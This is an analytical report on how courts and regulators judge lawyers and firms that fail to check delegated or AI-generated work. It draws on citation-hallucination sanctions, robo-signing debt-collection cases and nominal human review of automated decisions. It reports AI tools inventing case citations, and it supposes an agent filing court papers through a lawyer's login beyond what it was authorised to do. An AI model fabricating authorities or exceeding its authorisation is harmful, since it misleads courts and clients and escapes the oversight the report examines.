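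A right to complain helps only people who know that something has happened to them. The client knows because of the letter, but the contractor with the wrong deadline has no reason to call anyone until the claim has expired.

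## How courts and bar regulators judge supervisors who did not check

Courts and regulators have come close to holding supervisors responsible for bad results in some cases and only for poor supervision in others, depending largely on whether somebody signed a document. The difference matters if the contractor's deadline passes and the intake firm can show that it tested its agent, wrote a policy and trained its staff. If the firm is responsible for results, that record can at best reduce the penalty. But if it is responsible only for its supervision and took reasonable care, it did nothing wrong, however badly the contractor's case turned out.

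### Unsupervised staff before AI

In *In re Galbasini* (1990), the Arizona Supreme Court disciplined a lawyer who had let nonlawyers run a debt-collection business under his name with little supervision. In *Disciplinary Counsel v. Ball* (1993), the Ohio Supreme Court suspended a lawyer whose secretary had neglected probate cases for years and stolen from the estates. In *The Florida Bar v. Lawless* (1994), the Florida Supreme Court suspended a lawyer who had left an immigration matter largely to a paralegal, who mishandled it.

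The courts disciplined these lawyers for their own failure to supervise, not for their assistants' misconduct. Ohio's court accepted that a law office cannot run efficiently without delegation, but said that lawyers must not give up responsibility for the work they delegate.

The problems in these cases grew where ordinary parts of this kind of supervision were missing. The lawyer has to give assistants instructions, including what they must not do in the lawyer's name. The lawyer also needs access to the files and accounts, which is easy to lose when someone else runs the business day to day. Someone has to look at the work regularly, since anyone who opened a neglected probate file would have seen that nothing had happened in it for a year. And the lawyer has to respond to warnings, such as an overdue court filing or a client who calls to ask why nothing has happened.

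Access is the easiest of these to arrange for an AI agent, because software can log every step. A firm that can't say what its agent did will therefore have little excuse. The old cases are less helpful on how much error a supervisor may miss. The neglect in them was so extensive that no court had to decide whether a lawyer who reviewed the files every month and missed one mistake had supervised adequately.

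### Lawyers who signed work they had not checked

Judges are much stricter about signed court papers, where one document can be enough for a sanction. In *Smith v. Farwell* (2024), a Massachusetts lawyer filed papers that relied on fictitious cases. He blamed an associate and two recent law graduates who had not yet passed the bar, and said he knew little about AI. The judge accepted that he was sorry but still ordered him to pay $2,000, according to the ABA Journal.

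In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a family sued over a house fire they blamed on a hoverboard. One of their lawyers, Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan, used the firm's own AI platform to add case law to a set of motions, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The motions also carried the electronic signatures of his colleague T. Michael Morgan and of Taly Goody, the local counsel (a lawyer admitted in the court's district who joins out-of-town lawyers on a case). Neither Morgan nor Goody had read the motions. Judge Kelly Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each.

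In *Lexos Media v. Overstock* (2026), a patent case, the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed filings with invented or misrepresented legal authorities had broken Rule 11. It released one of them from further sanctions and punished the rest in proportion to their part in the violations. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports that Sandeep Seth, who took responsibility for the brief, had to pay $5,000, lost his admission to the court and had to report himself to the disciplinary authorities. Two lawyers from another firm paid $3,000 each. One of them also had to file a certificate describing the firm's internal procedures, so his penalty covered future supervision as well as the brief.

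Courts have held lawyers responsible for work done outside the firm. The Alberta Court of Appeal ordered a lawyer to pay C$17,500 personally after a contractor drafted a written argument that cited invented authorities. *Bare Bones Briefs* (2026) describes the penalty as reportedly the highest of its kind in Canada, but unlikely to deter anyone because neither of the related judgments names the lawyer. In *Ader*, a New York case, the court likewise held that relying on other people's research does not excuse false citations, according to the American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

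Firing the subordinate has not been a defence either. A lawyer named Anderson admitted to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania that she had wrongly relied on others' work, and fired her firm's junior attorney. The judge still sanctioned her and her co-counsel over at least eight false citations. One had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers as a lesson, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

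Courts have responded differently to lawyers who say they lacked time to check. The US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana (2025) pointed out that it had ruled on a motion, and found a non-existent citation, in less time than the lawyer had been given to write the brief. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more forgiving, finding that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules over AI-generated authorities but imposing $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The brief's late arrival did not excuse his breach, but it probably helped him avoid a sanction.

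Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, although these rulings look like liability for bad results. A lawyer who opened every cited case and was misled by a faulty database would have a good defence. The distinction rarely matters for invented citations, because any adequate check would have found the error, so the error is nearly proof that nobody checked. It would matter for a brief that left out the leading case against the client, because a careful lawyer can miss that. The invented-citation rulings don't settle how hard a signer must look.

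Courts and bar regulators also don't let signers check only the work that looks suspicious. Leslie Levin, a law professor interviewed by the ABA Journal, says a supervising lawyer generally can't tell from reading a brief whether someone used AI to write it. Lucian Pera, a legal-ethics lawyer interviewed for the same article, once worked for a lawyer who pulled every case from the library to check associates' work. Pera doesn't always go that far, but he accepts responsibility when he doesn't.

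### Two firms that each passed the work on

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used several AI tools to outline a brief. He sent the outline to a second firm, K&L Gates, which worked it into the brief without knowing he had used AI. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge serving as special master (someone a court appoints to handle part of a case), could not find two of the authorities cited in a brief and asked the lawyers about them. The lawyers removed those two but left at least six other AI-generated errors in the brief they refiled. Wilner rejected the briefs, denied the lawyers' request for evidence, and ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100. He did not fine the individual lawyers, who had admitted what happened. He wrote that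 the invented authorities had at first persuaded him and that he had almost relied on them in an order.

The case shows how work can go unchecked when it changes hands, because each side relies on the other to check it. K&L Gates could reasonably expect an outline from experienced co-counsel to cite real cases, and the lawyer who wrote the outline could expect the firm finishing the brief to check it. The intake agent has the same problem at each of its steps, since the letter-writing step relies on the conflict search without checking it. A firm that adds a second agent to check the first needs to make sure each agent's task includes the check that the other leaves out.

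### Firms that escaped sanctions

By contrast, the court in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) sanctioned individual lawyers but not their firm. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions in a lawsuit about an Alabama prison. A colleague had drafted the motions, and William Lunsford, who led the practice group, was named on them. Neither of them checked the citations Reeves had added.

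Judge Anna Manasco disqualified all three from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give the ruling to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. Manasco thought fines and embarrassment were no longer deterring anyone. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI and required approval before they used it for research. She did not sanction the firm because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct and had responded well once it came to light.

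The number of cases since then supports her doubt about fines, although growing use of AI would have raised it anyway. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 US federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. In Britain, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* had recorded 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October.

The most detailed ruling on a firm's position came from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes. In January 2026 Richard Rollo, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief that contained invented quotations and misstated what real cases had decided. The other side pointed this out on January 27, and the next day he filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. Rollo blamed the original mistake on an oversight in a paralegal's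 review, complained that his opponents had gone to the court without talking to him first, and insisted that the authorities he cited were real and supported his arguments.

Vice Chancellor Lori Will rejected each of these points in her July 1 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026). She called the duties of candour and reasonable inquiry "nondelegable" and wrote that counsel cannot discharge them by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program. She added that lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has given a court false citations.

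Will also ordered separate affidavits from Rollo and the firm, and her questions are a good guide to what a court wants to know. Rollo had to say who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what he had told the paralegals to check and with which tools, and whether he had read the underlying cases before filing his correction. The firm had to produce the written AI policies in force at the time, explain how it told the people involved about them, and describe its safeguards and training. Under the court's version of Rule 11, a firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless it shows "exceptional circumstances".

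The firm and Rollo apologised in July and asked not to be sanctioned, as Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reported. In August another firm asked to submit more facts about what it called inconsistencies in their account, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*.

Will decided the matter on November 13. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally for "a lack of care", as quoted in the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).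 She did not send him for training because he had already taken several courses on the subject and helped run the firm's own.

The firm paid nothing. Its July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to check that anything AI produced was accurate and complete, and over 200 of its employees had taken its course on AI ethics by the time Rollo filed the brief. Brinsa reports that Will treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances.

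### Leaders of the profession in England and Australia

The High Court in England said in *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that it will examine the conduct of the people in charge. The judgment dealt with two cases. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious.

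The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings, in the barrister's case partly because nobody had yet established whether the people responsible for her training had supervised her properly and given her suitable work. The court therefore accepted that poor supervision could reduce a subordinate's blame, and left others to investigate whether the supervisors were also to blame.

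The court also told heads of chambers (the offices barristers share) and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone understands their duties when using AI. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that judges at future hearings of this kind would ask whether leaders had done so. Circulating a policy might be practical, but to show that it was effective, a leader would need some evidence that people followed it.

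In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), misleading letters to the court made a judge doubt whether he could rely on the other documents that Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, had produced for the application. He ordered the people who worked on the case to explain in witness statements how the letters came about, and to confirm those statements in court. Pinsent Masons then referred itself to the solicitors' regulator, and three of its solicitors also faced referral, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026).

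An Australian family court addressed supervision more directly. A solicitor said that her paralegal had used AI to alphabetize a list of authorities and sort it under headings, and that she had since dismissed the paralegal. The judges observed that she had not said which program the paralegal used, or what training, supervision or guidance the paralegal had received. Two barristers who had worked on the documents accepted responsibility but said they had not used AI themselves. The court referred all three lawyers to the regulator, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Solicitor, two counsel referred to regulator for AI use*.

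Even a task as simple as sorting a list may need supervision. If the solicitor's account is right, a tool asked to rearrange authorities introduced false ones that ended up before the court. Filevine's green category, which lets agents do clerical work freely, would probably have included this task.

### What excuses and what aggravates

The same fact can count very differently for the person who signed and for the firm.

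| Factor | Person who signed | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Personal signature | Led to a finding of breach in *Wadsworth*, *Lexos* and *Leiske*, even if others had done the checking or made the error | Makes the firm jointly responsible under Rule 11, absent exceptional circumstances |
| Prior policy | Did not protect the signers in *Johnson* or Rollo in *Leiske* | Helped to spare the firm in both |
| Training | Did not protect Rollo, who helped to run it | Helped to spare Richards Layton |
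| Warning signs | Rollo's false correction made his position worse | A second faulty brief counted against both firms in *Lacey* |
| Candour afterwards | Helped individuals in *Lacey* and, it seems, local counsel in Delaware | Did not save the two firms in *Lacey* from paying |

A written policy has therefore protected firms more than the people who signed the filings, because their duties differ. The signer has vouched to the court for a particular document, while a firm cannot itself read a case, so a court judges it on the measures it set up. In effect, courts have expected full review of the citations from the signer and system-level supervision from the firm.

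This conclusion rests mainly on *Johnson* and *Leiske*, and there is reason to be uneasy about *Leiske*. Many large firms now have an AI policy and a training course. If having both counts as exceptional, the exception could cover most large firms, and joint responsibility would fall mainly on small ones. Richards Layton had also put Rollo in charge of trying out the tool, so his mistake was arguably also a failure of the firm's supervisory system. The best defence of the ruling is that the policy required the check Rollo skipped, and a firm has limited control over a senior lawyer who knows the rule and doesn't follow it.

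A policy that tells an experienced lawyer to review everything is also easy for a firm to write. If the firm then gives that lawyer more work than anyone could review, the policy mainly determines who takes the blame, much as in Elish's crumple zone. A court could guard against this by asking how many hours the firm had set aside for checking. Will asked about policies, communication, safeguards and training, but not about workload.

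Policies can also become weaker without anyone deciding that the risk has fallen. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a firm of about 440 lawyers that once required approval from its leadership and IT department before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time a false citation appeared in one of its briefs, the firm required only that the lawyer who had used the tool review its output "meticulously". Lead counsel argued that it was one citation out of 58, and said he did not regard reading the cases as part of his final review.

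The lawyer who drafted that brief had published an article about the dangers of using AI without verifying its output, and another court had already sanctioned the lawyer over at least 12 invalid citations. Like Rollo, this lawyer knew about the problem and still did not check. Sanctions rulings record only the failures, and nobody knows how many false citations trained lawyers caught before filing, so these cases do not show that training is useless. But a prior sanction is a specific warning about one person, and a supervisor who knows of it can check that person's next brief.

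### The first letter after the mistake

A lawyer's response to having an error pointed out can matter as much as the error. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) advises lawyers to tell the court promptly, file a fully correct version, take full responsibility, and explain how the error happened and how they will prevent another. It adds that Rollo's side had won the underlying dispute, but the AI problem overshadowed the win and was still getting worse seven months after the brief.

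Rollo corrected his brief within a day, but correcting it properly required opening the cited cases, which he had not done before filing. The lawyers in *Lacey* made a similar mistake when they removed only the two citations Wilner had asked about. When someone else finds an error, it is evidence that the rest of the document may be wrong too, so a supervisor who fixes only that error may leave others in place.

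Some lawyers make matters worse by how they respond to the court. Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that the false quotations in it came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his duty of candour. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a judge ordered a lawyer named Webb to explain how he had supervised a colleague involved in filing a brief with a fake citation. Webb did not respond, and the court then ordered him to explain why he should not be sanctioned for disobeying the first order.

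When a lawyer disclosed his own AI errors to the US District Court for the District of Delaware, the judge distinguished his case from others involving invented citations. Candour is the one factor a supervisor can still control after the filing, but it is not a complete defence. The lawyer in *Smith v. Farwell* was contrite and still had to pay a sanction.

### Agents that act without a signature

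Rule 11 does not cover a calendar entry, which nobody signs, or a demand letter that never goes to court. If the intake firm faced discipline over its agent's two mistakes, the regulator would therefore have to rely on the "reasonable efforts" standard, which puts the firm closer to the lawyer in *Ball* than to those in *Wadsworth*. The regulator probably would not find against the firm over one wrong date, but it might over a year of wrong dates that nobody looked at.

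The case that matters most for agents falls between these, and no ruling described here has tested whether a deliberate decision not to check can be reasonable. Suppose the firm tested the agent on sixty old enquiries, reads one file in ten, and deliberately leaves the other nine unchecked. The lawyers in the old discipline cases had no comparable plan, and those in the AI cases skipped a check that everybody agreed was necessary. The contract-summary example in the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 supports the firm, but the opinion is only an ethics committee's advice.

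It is also unclear who would take the signer's place. One partner may have approved the purchase, another may have written the agent's instructions, and an associate may have switched it on. The Kansas court was able to divide the blame among five lawyers partly because their names were on the papers. An authority charter of the kind Meyers and Adler propose would name someone, but approving an agent's powers in advance is a much weaker promise than certifying one brief, and a court might not apply it to each thing the agent does.

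When Rules 5.1 and 5.3 hold a supervisor responsible for known misconduct, they require actual knowledge, which a tribunal may infer from the circumstances. If an agent's log shows for weeks that the agent never searches former company names, but nobody reads the log, the partner probably lacks actual knowledge. A regulator could still treat the unread log as a failure to make reasonable efforts, much as the SEC faulted Knight over its 97 unread emails.

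Even in court, an agent could file a paper under a lawyer's signature without any person deciding to sign it. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5, a filing counts as signed by a lawyer if it goes through that lawyer's electronic account, carries their name in the signature block, and has their authorisation. An agent with the lawyer's login can use the account and fill in the signature block, but the authorisation must come from the lawyer. If the lawyer told the agent to file the response when it was ready, a court could well treat that instruction as authorisation and hold the lawyer to a paper that no person had read. It did not help Morgan and Goody that they had not read the motions that carried their names.

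If an agent filed a paper after the lawyer had forbidden it to, the paper might not be validly signed. The court would then have to strike it unless someone promptly supplied a valid signature, but would find it harder to punish the lawyer under Rule 11. Judge Manasco could not use Rule 11 in *Johnson* because it does not apply to discovery motions, so she relied on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. That power generally requires bad faith or something close to it, and she found recklessness extreme enough to qualify. A lawyer who gave an agent a login and a clear instruction not to file may have been careless but not reckless.

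## When a review is too brief or too weak to count

Two of the lawyers in *Wadsworth* never read the motions that carried their names. It is harder to judge a supervisor who looked at the work, but only briefly or without the documents that would have revealed a mistake. US courts have examined this problem most closely in debt collection, where law firms used software to prepare lawsuits in bulk long before AI agents. Their process resembled the intake agent's. Data about a claim came in, programs checked it, a demand for payment went out, and a lawyer approved the lawsuit at the end.

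### Four seconds

Midland Funding, a company that buys unpaid debts, said it owned Daniel Bock's credit card debt and hired the New Jersey law firm Pressler & Pressler to collect about $8,000. Midland sent the firm basic data, such as Bock's address, balance and recent payment dates. Staff who were not lawyers checked that nothing was missing, and software checked for signs that he had died or gone bankrupt. When he did not answer a demand letter, other staff checked the time limit for suing and filled in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

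The complaint then went into an electronic queue for Ralph Gulko, the only lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey suits. One of his monitors showed the complaint, and the other showed Midland's data and any warnings. If the two matched and nothing looked unusual, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing. On October 20, 2011, he had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected ten.

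An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so Gulko had at most 43 seconds for each of 673 complaints, even if he took no breaks and did no other work. On his busiest days, with 1,000 complaints, he had 29 seconds. At four seconds each, he would have finished all 673 in 45 minutes. His caseload ruled out a long review, but it doesn't explain why this one was so short.

Bock sued the firm under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law that forbids debt collectors to mislead people. He argued that a lawyer's signature implies that a lawyer has considered the case, and that no lawyer had considered his. Judge Kevin McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, agreed. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer who signs it has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to form a good-faith belief that the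 facts and the law support the claim. Software and staff may still do almost all the preparation, he wrote, because the Act "does not mandate drudgery or enshrine outmoded business methods".

Pressler's process failed because all its checks relied on the same data. Staff and programs checked that the data was complete and looked for reasons not to sue. Nobody opened the card agreement, which would have shown which law applied, or the contract by which Midland acquired the debt. Yet the complaint's first allegation was that Midland owned the account. Gulko compared the complaint with Midland's data again, but that comparison could not show whether the data was right.

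The complaint's template had also mistakenly left the word "defendant(s)" in front of the name of HSBC, the bank that issued the card, so the complaint appeared to describe the bank as a defendant. Someone reading the one-page document carefully would probably have noticed, but someone comparing names and amounts on two screens could easily have missed it.

Pressler objected that the complaint's allegations were not false. McNulty called this a red herring, because the complaint was misleading in implying that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. A correct result therefore does not show that the review was real. The intake firm couldn't defend a four-second approval by showing that the agent's letter was accurate.

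McNulty did not hold that a four-second review is always inadequate. He wrote that the length of the final review might matter less if the lawyer had learned the relevant contents of the card agreement and the chain of ownership in some other way. For example, a lawyer who spent Monday reading Midland's contracts might need very little time for each complaint on Tuesday.

An AI agent could make this exception important, because it can read the card agreement and summarise it for the lawyer. In *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), a federal judge in New York held that a review by someone else, even another lawyer, is no substitute for an independent review by the lawyer who signs. McNulty later cited this ruling with approval but set a more general standard. Under either approach, a lawyer would be unwise to rely on the agent's summary without opening the agreement, especially as the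 agent may have left out the clause that matters.

### What happened on appeal

Pressler appealed, and two federal agencies supported Bock in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Federal Trade Commission* (2015). They accepted that a lawyer may rely on automated processes, but said the lawyer must still make the final professional judgment that suing is appropriate. That judgment requires some inquiry into whether the debt is valid, and a client's word that the debt is overdue is generally not enough.

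The appeal court never decided whether they were right. While the case was pending, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Spokeo v. Robins* that people who sue over a breach of a statute must have suffered a concrete harm. Judge Marjorie Rendell (2016), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Bock had. McNulty (2017), in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that he had and restored the $1,000 judgment, the most the Act allows without proof of actual loss. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Court Finds Lack Of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient For Article III Standing* (2017) pointed out that the question of what counts as meaningful involvement remained unanswered. The standard for complaints therefore comes from a trial judge, whose rulings do not bind other courts.

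Consumer Financial Services Law (2016) describes several New Jersey decisions that declined to extend the Bock ruling to other debtors. In one, the court dismissed a claim as speculative because the debtor hadn't stated how many lawyers the firm employed, how many had reviewed the complaint, or over what period. A debtor is unlikely to know any of this before suing. Bock won using the opposing firm's computer records, and a firm that kept no such records would have been harder to challenge.

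### Documents, a login and a certificate

The CFPB also took action against three collection firms directly. In 2014 it sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia firm, alleging that the firm had filed more than 350,000 suits there between 2009 and 2013, and that one lawyer had signed more than 130,000 suits in two years. At 250 working days a year, that is more than 260 a day, or less than two minutes each in an eight-hour day.

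The firm settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid a $3.1 million penalty. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016) replaced the vague word "meaningful" with a list of records the firm must have before suing. The original lender's records must show the debtor's name, part of the account number, the amount claimed and, if the firm is suing for breach of contract, the contract terms. The firm also needs a document the debtor signed when opening the account, or a record of the debtor using the account. If someone has bought the debt, the firm needs proof of every sale, and each document must refer to that particular debt.

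The lawyer named on the lawsuit must log in to the debtor's file through software that records the access, review the lender's records, and certify that the suit complies with the order. The lawyer must also confirm that the time limit for suing has not passed, that bankruptcy does not bar the claim, and that the debtor's identity and address are correct. For these checks, the lawyer may use "methods or means proven to be historically reliable and accurate".

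The order therefore allows automation where a method has a good record, but requires the lawyer to look at the evidence for the debt. The intake firm could divide its work the same way. A lawyer would read the building contract and the invoices, and the firm would leave the deadline to its checking program after testing the program on old files.

The bureau reached a similar settlement with Pressler in 2016. It found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm and two partners had to pay $1 million, obtain and review documents for each account before suing, and keep an electronic record showing they followed the proper procedures.

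The case against Forster & Garbus, a New York law firm, shows that a reviewer needs documents to check as well as time. The CFPB alleged that fewer than a dozen lawyers had filed more than 99,000 suits from 2014 through 2016. If 11 lawyers had shared them equally over 250 working days a year, each would have filed about 12 a day, which leaves 40 minutes per suit, ample time to read a credit card agreement. But the bureau also alleged that the firm had documents to support only a fraction of the debts, so in many cases the lawyer would have had nothing to read. The proposed settlement required the firm to have the documents, to certify that a lawyer named on the complaint had reviewed them, and to drop any pending suit for which it could not do this within 120 days.

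A lawyer can still meet these requirements with a nominal review. The Hanna order sets no minimum time, so a lawyer could log in, open the documents and certify the suit in a few seconds. Myers (2016), in *Law Firm Assessed $3.1 Million Fine*, advises collection firms to note each review in the file and to keep a checklist of what the lawyer looked at. Both help to prove that a review took place, but not that the lawyer read anything. A log of when the lawyer opened and closed each document is better evidence, though it can't show whether the lawyer was paying attention. Software can produce this log without extra work for the lawyer.

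### Letters that no lawyer reviewed

The bureau lost its case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm that had sent 4.2 million demand letters in just over six years. The letters carried the firm's name and the words "Attorneys at Law". The firm conceded that its lawyers did not review every account or judge whether each debt was valid before a letter went out. Under the reasoning in *Bock*, this seems worse than a four-second review.

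After a four-day trial in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.*, Judge Donald Nugent (2018) ruled for the firm, finding that its lawyers had been "meaningfully and substantially involved." They investigated new clients, obtained warranties that the debts were valid, and examined a sample of the account documents. They wrote the letters and set the criteria that software used to remove accounts that should not receive one. They also trained the staff and audited their work. According to Severson, the firm argued that it reviewed debts at the level of the portfolio, not the account, which this report calls system-level supervision.

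The two rulings can be reconciled because the documents made different claims. Gulko had personally signed a court paper, while Weltman's letters carried only the firm's name, did not mention a lawsuit, and did not say that a lawyer had looked at the debtor's case. Weltman also required a lawyer to review the account before suing, and its lawyers had looked at some of the underlying documents. Nobody at Pressler had checked the card agreement or the sale of the debt.

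Several appeal courts, including the one that covers New Jersey, had held that a collection letter from a law firm can itself be misleading if no lawyer has considered the debtor's case. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), a lawyer glanced at each debtor's data for a few seconds, and the court still found his involvement too superficial. Nugent, whose court is in another part of the country, treated the question as dependent on all the circumstances, which is in some tension with these rulings.

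He also had a separate reason to rule for Weltman. The bureau had no evidence that the words "Attorneys at Law" influenced anyone's decision to pay. Its expert, a marketing professor, had found that 40% of people who read the letter thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, but so did 20% of those who read a version that described the firm as a collection service. Under questioning, the professor acknowledged that he had delegated much of the survey work, but said he was still "meaningfully involved" because the people who did it had worked under his guidance and supervision.

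*Weltman* helps a firm that wants its agent to send routine letters without a lawyer reading each one. It doesn't establish that such supervision is enough to protect people from mistakes, because the court had to decide only whether the letters were misleading. The intake firm's letter to its own client would have been as harmful with or without a lawyer's name at the bottom.

### A definition that neither side wanted

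In 2019 the CFPB tried to settle the matter by proposing a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who follows specified steps. A lawyer would have counted as meaningfully involved after drafting or reviewing the court paper, personally reviewing the supporting information, and concluding that the claims had a basis in fact and law. The proposal did not list the documents a lawyer had to see. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's final collections rule* (2020) notes that the proposal drew heavily on Rule 11 and seemed somewhat more relaxed than the bureau's earlier settlements.

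Consumer advocates thought the bureau's proposed provision was too lenient. The industry questioned whether the bureau had the authority to make such a rule and whether courts had been right to require meaningful involvement. Some also feared that a new definition would lead to more lawsuits. According to NASCUS's *Final debt collection communications rule issued* (2020), the bureau had meant the provision to bring clarity but dropped it after receiving many questions and comments. The National Creditors Bar Association's *CFPB Publishes Final Rule on Debt Collection Practices* called the omission "a major victory for the debt collection bar", although the provision would have protected collection lawyers.

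Their reaction makes sense if they expected to do better without a definition. A collection firm that accepted the safe harbour would in practice have accepted that a lawyer must personally review the supporting information in every case, which is expensive at 300 cases a day. Firms that use agents may likewise prefer risking an occasional penalty under a vague standard to paying for reviewers all the time under a precise one.

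### Oaths, medical claims, drivers and credit scores

The same practice occurred on a larger scale in the US mortgage industry. To repossess a home through the courts, a mortgage company usually had to file an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts. In 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he had been signing around 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute, without personal knowledge of the facts in them. The practice became known as robo-signing, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

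Stephan would have needed to read the loan records, not just spend more time, because he was swearing that he knew facts he could have learned only from those records. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia set a similar rule for the Hanna firm, which may not submit an affidavit from someone who falsely claims to know about a debt or to have reviewed the documents.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged claims where the test or treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and the doctors could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the report, saying the system sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care because the review took place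 after treatment. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the lawsuit but let the rest go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

A doctor's approval of a rejected claim implies a medical judgment about the patient, and nobody can make one in 1.2 seconds without the patient's file. Cigna's best argument is that matching a test to a list is a job for software, so the doctor had little to add. If so, Cigna could have told patients that software had rejected their claims.

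European courts assess human review under the data protection rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Uber used software to detect suspected fraud by its drivers, then closed several of their accounts. It said its employees had reviewed the cases and two of them had to agree before it dismissed a driver. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human involvement was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding. Having two reviewers didn't help Uber, because two people who see the same fraud alert without the driver's explanation are likely to make the same mistake.

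SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their loans, and banks used the scores to decide whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that only the banks made decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan almost every time the score was poor. The process therefore still counted as automated, even though a bank employee could in theory have ignored the score.

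Britain has since put the idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A company with a nominal reviewer therefore still owes people the safeguards for automated decisions, including the chance to contest the decision and have a person look at it. This addresses the problem Wilson and colleagues identified, where a token reviewer takes away someone's right to a real one. But the Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone assessing the involvement to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and lets ministers add detail through regulations.

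### A test for meaningful review

These cases support the four conditions for meaningful review set out at the start: information, time, competence and authority. They also suggest keeping a record of what the reviewer changed, so that people outside the firm can tell whether the conditions were met. The table applies the test to Gulko's review of Bock's complaint and to a partner at the intake firm who spends five minutes reviewing the agent's demand letter.

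| Condition | Gulko and Bock's complaint | The partner and the demand letter |
|---|---|---|
| Information: can the reviewer see what would reveal a mistake? | No. He had Midland's data but not the card agreement or proof that Midland owned the debt | For the sum owed, yes, if the invoices are attached. For the conflict, no, because the letter does not show the customer's former name |
| Time: can the reviewer read it and think about it? | No. He spent four seconds | Yes |
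| Competence: would the reviewer recognise a mistake? | Probably. He was a lawyer who handled these cases every day | Yes |
| Authority: can the reviewer stop it? | Yes. He rejected ten complaints that day | Yes |
| Record: what has the reviewer changed, and why? | Ten rejections, for reasons the ruling does not give | None until the firm starts keeping one |

A review must meet all of the first four conditions, because strength in one does not make up for lacking another. The partner could spend an hour on the letter and still miss the conflict. A review can also be meaningful for one mistake and nominal for another, as the partner's is, so a firm should ask which mistakes each review is meant to catch.

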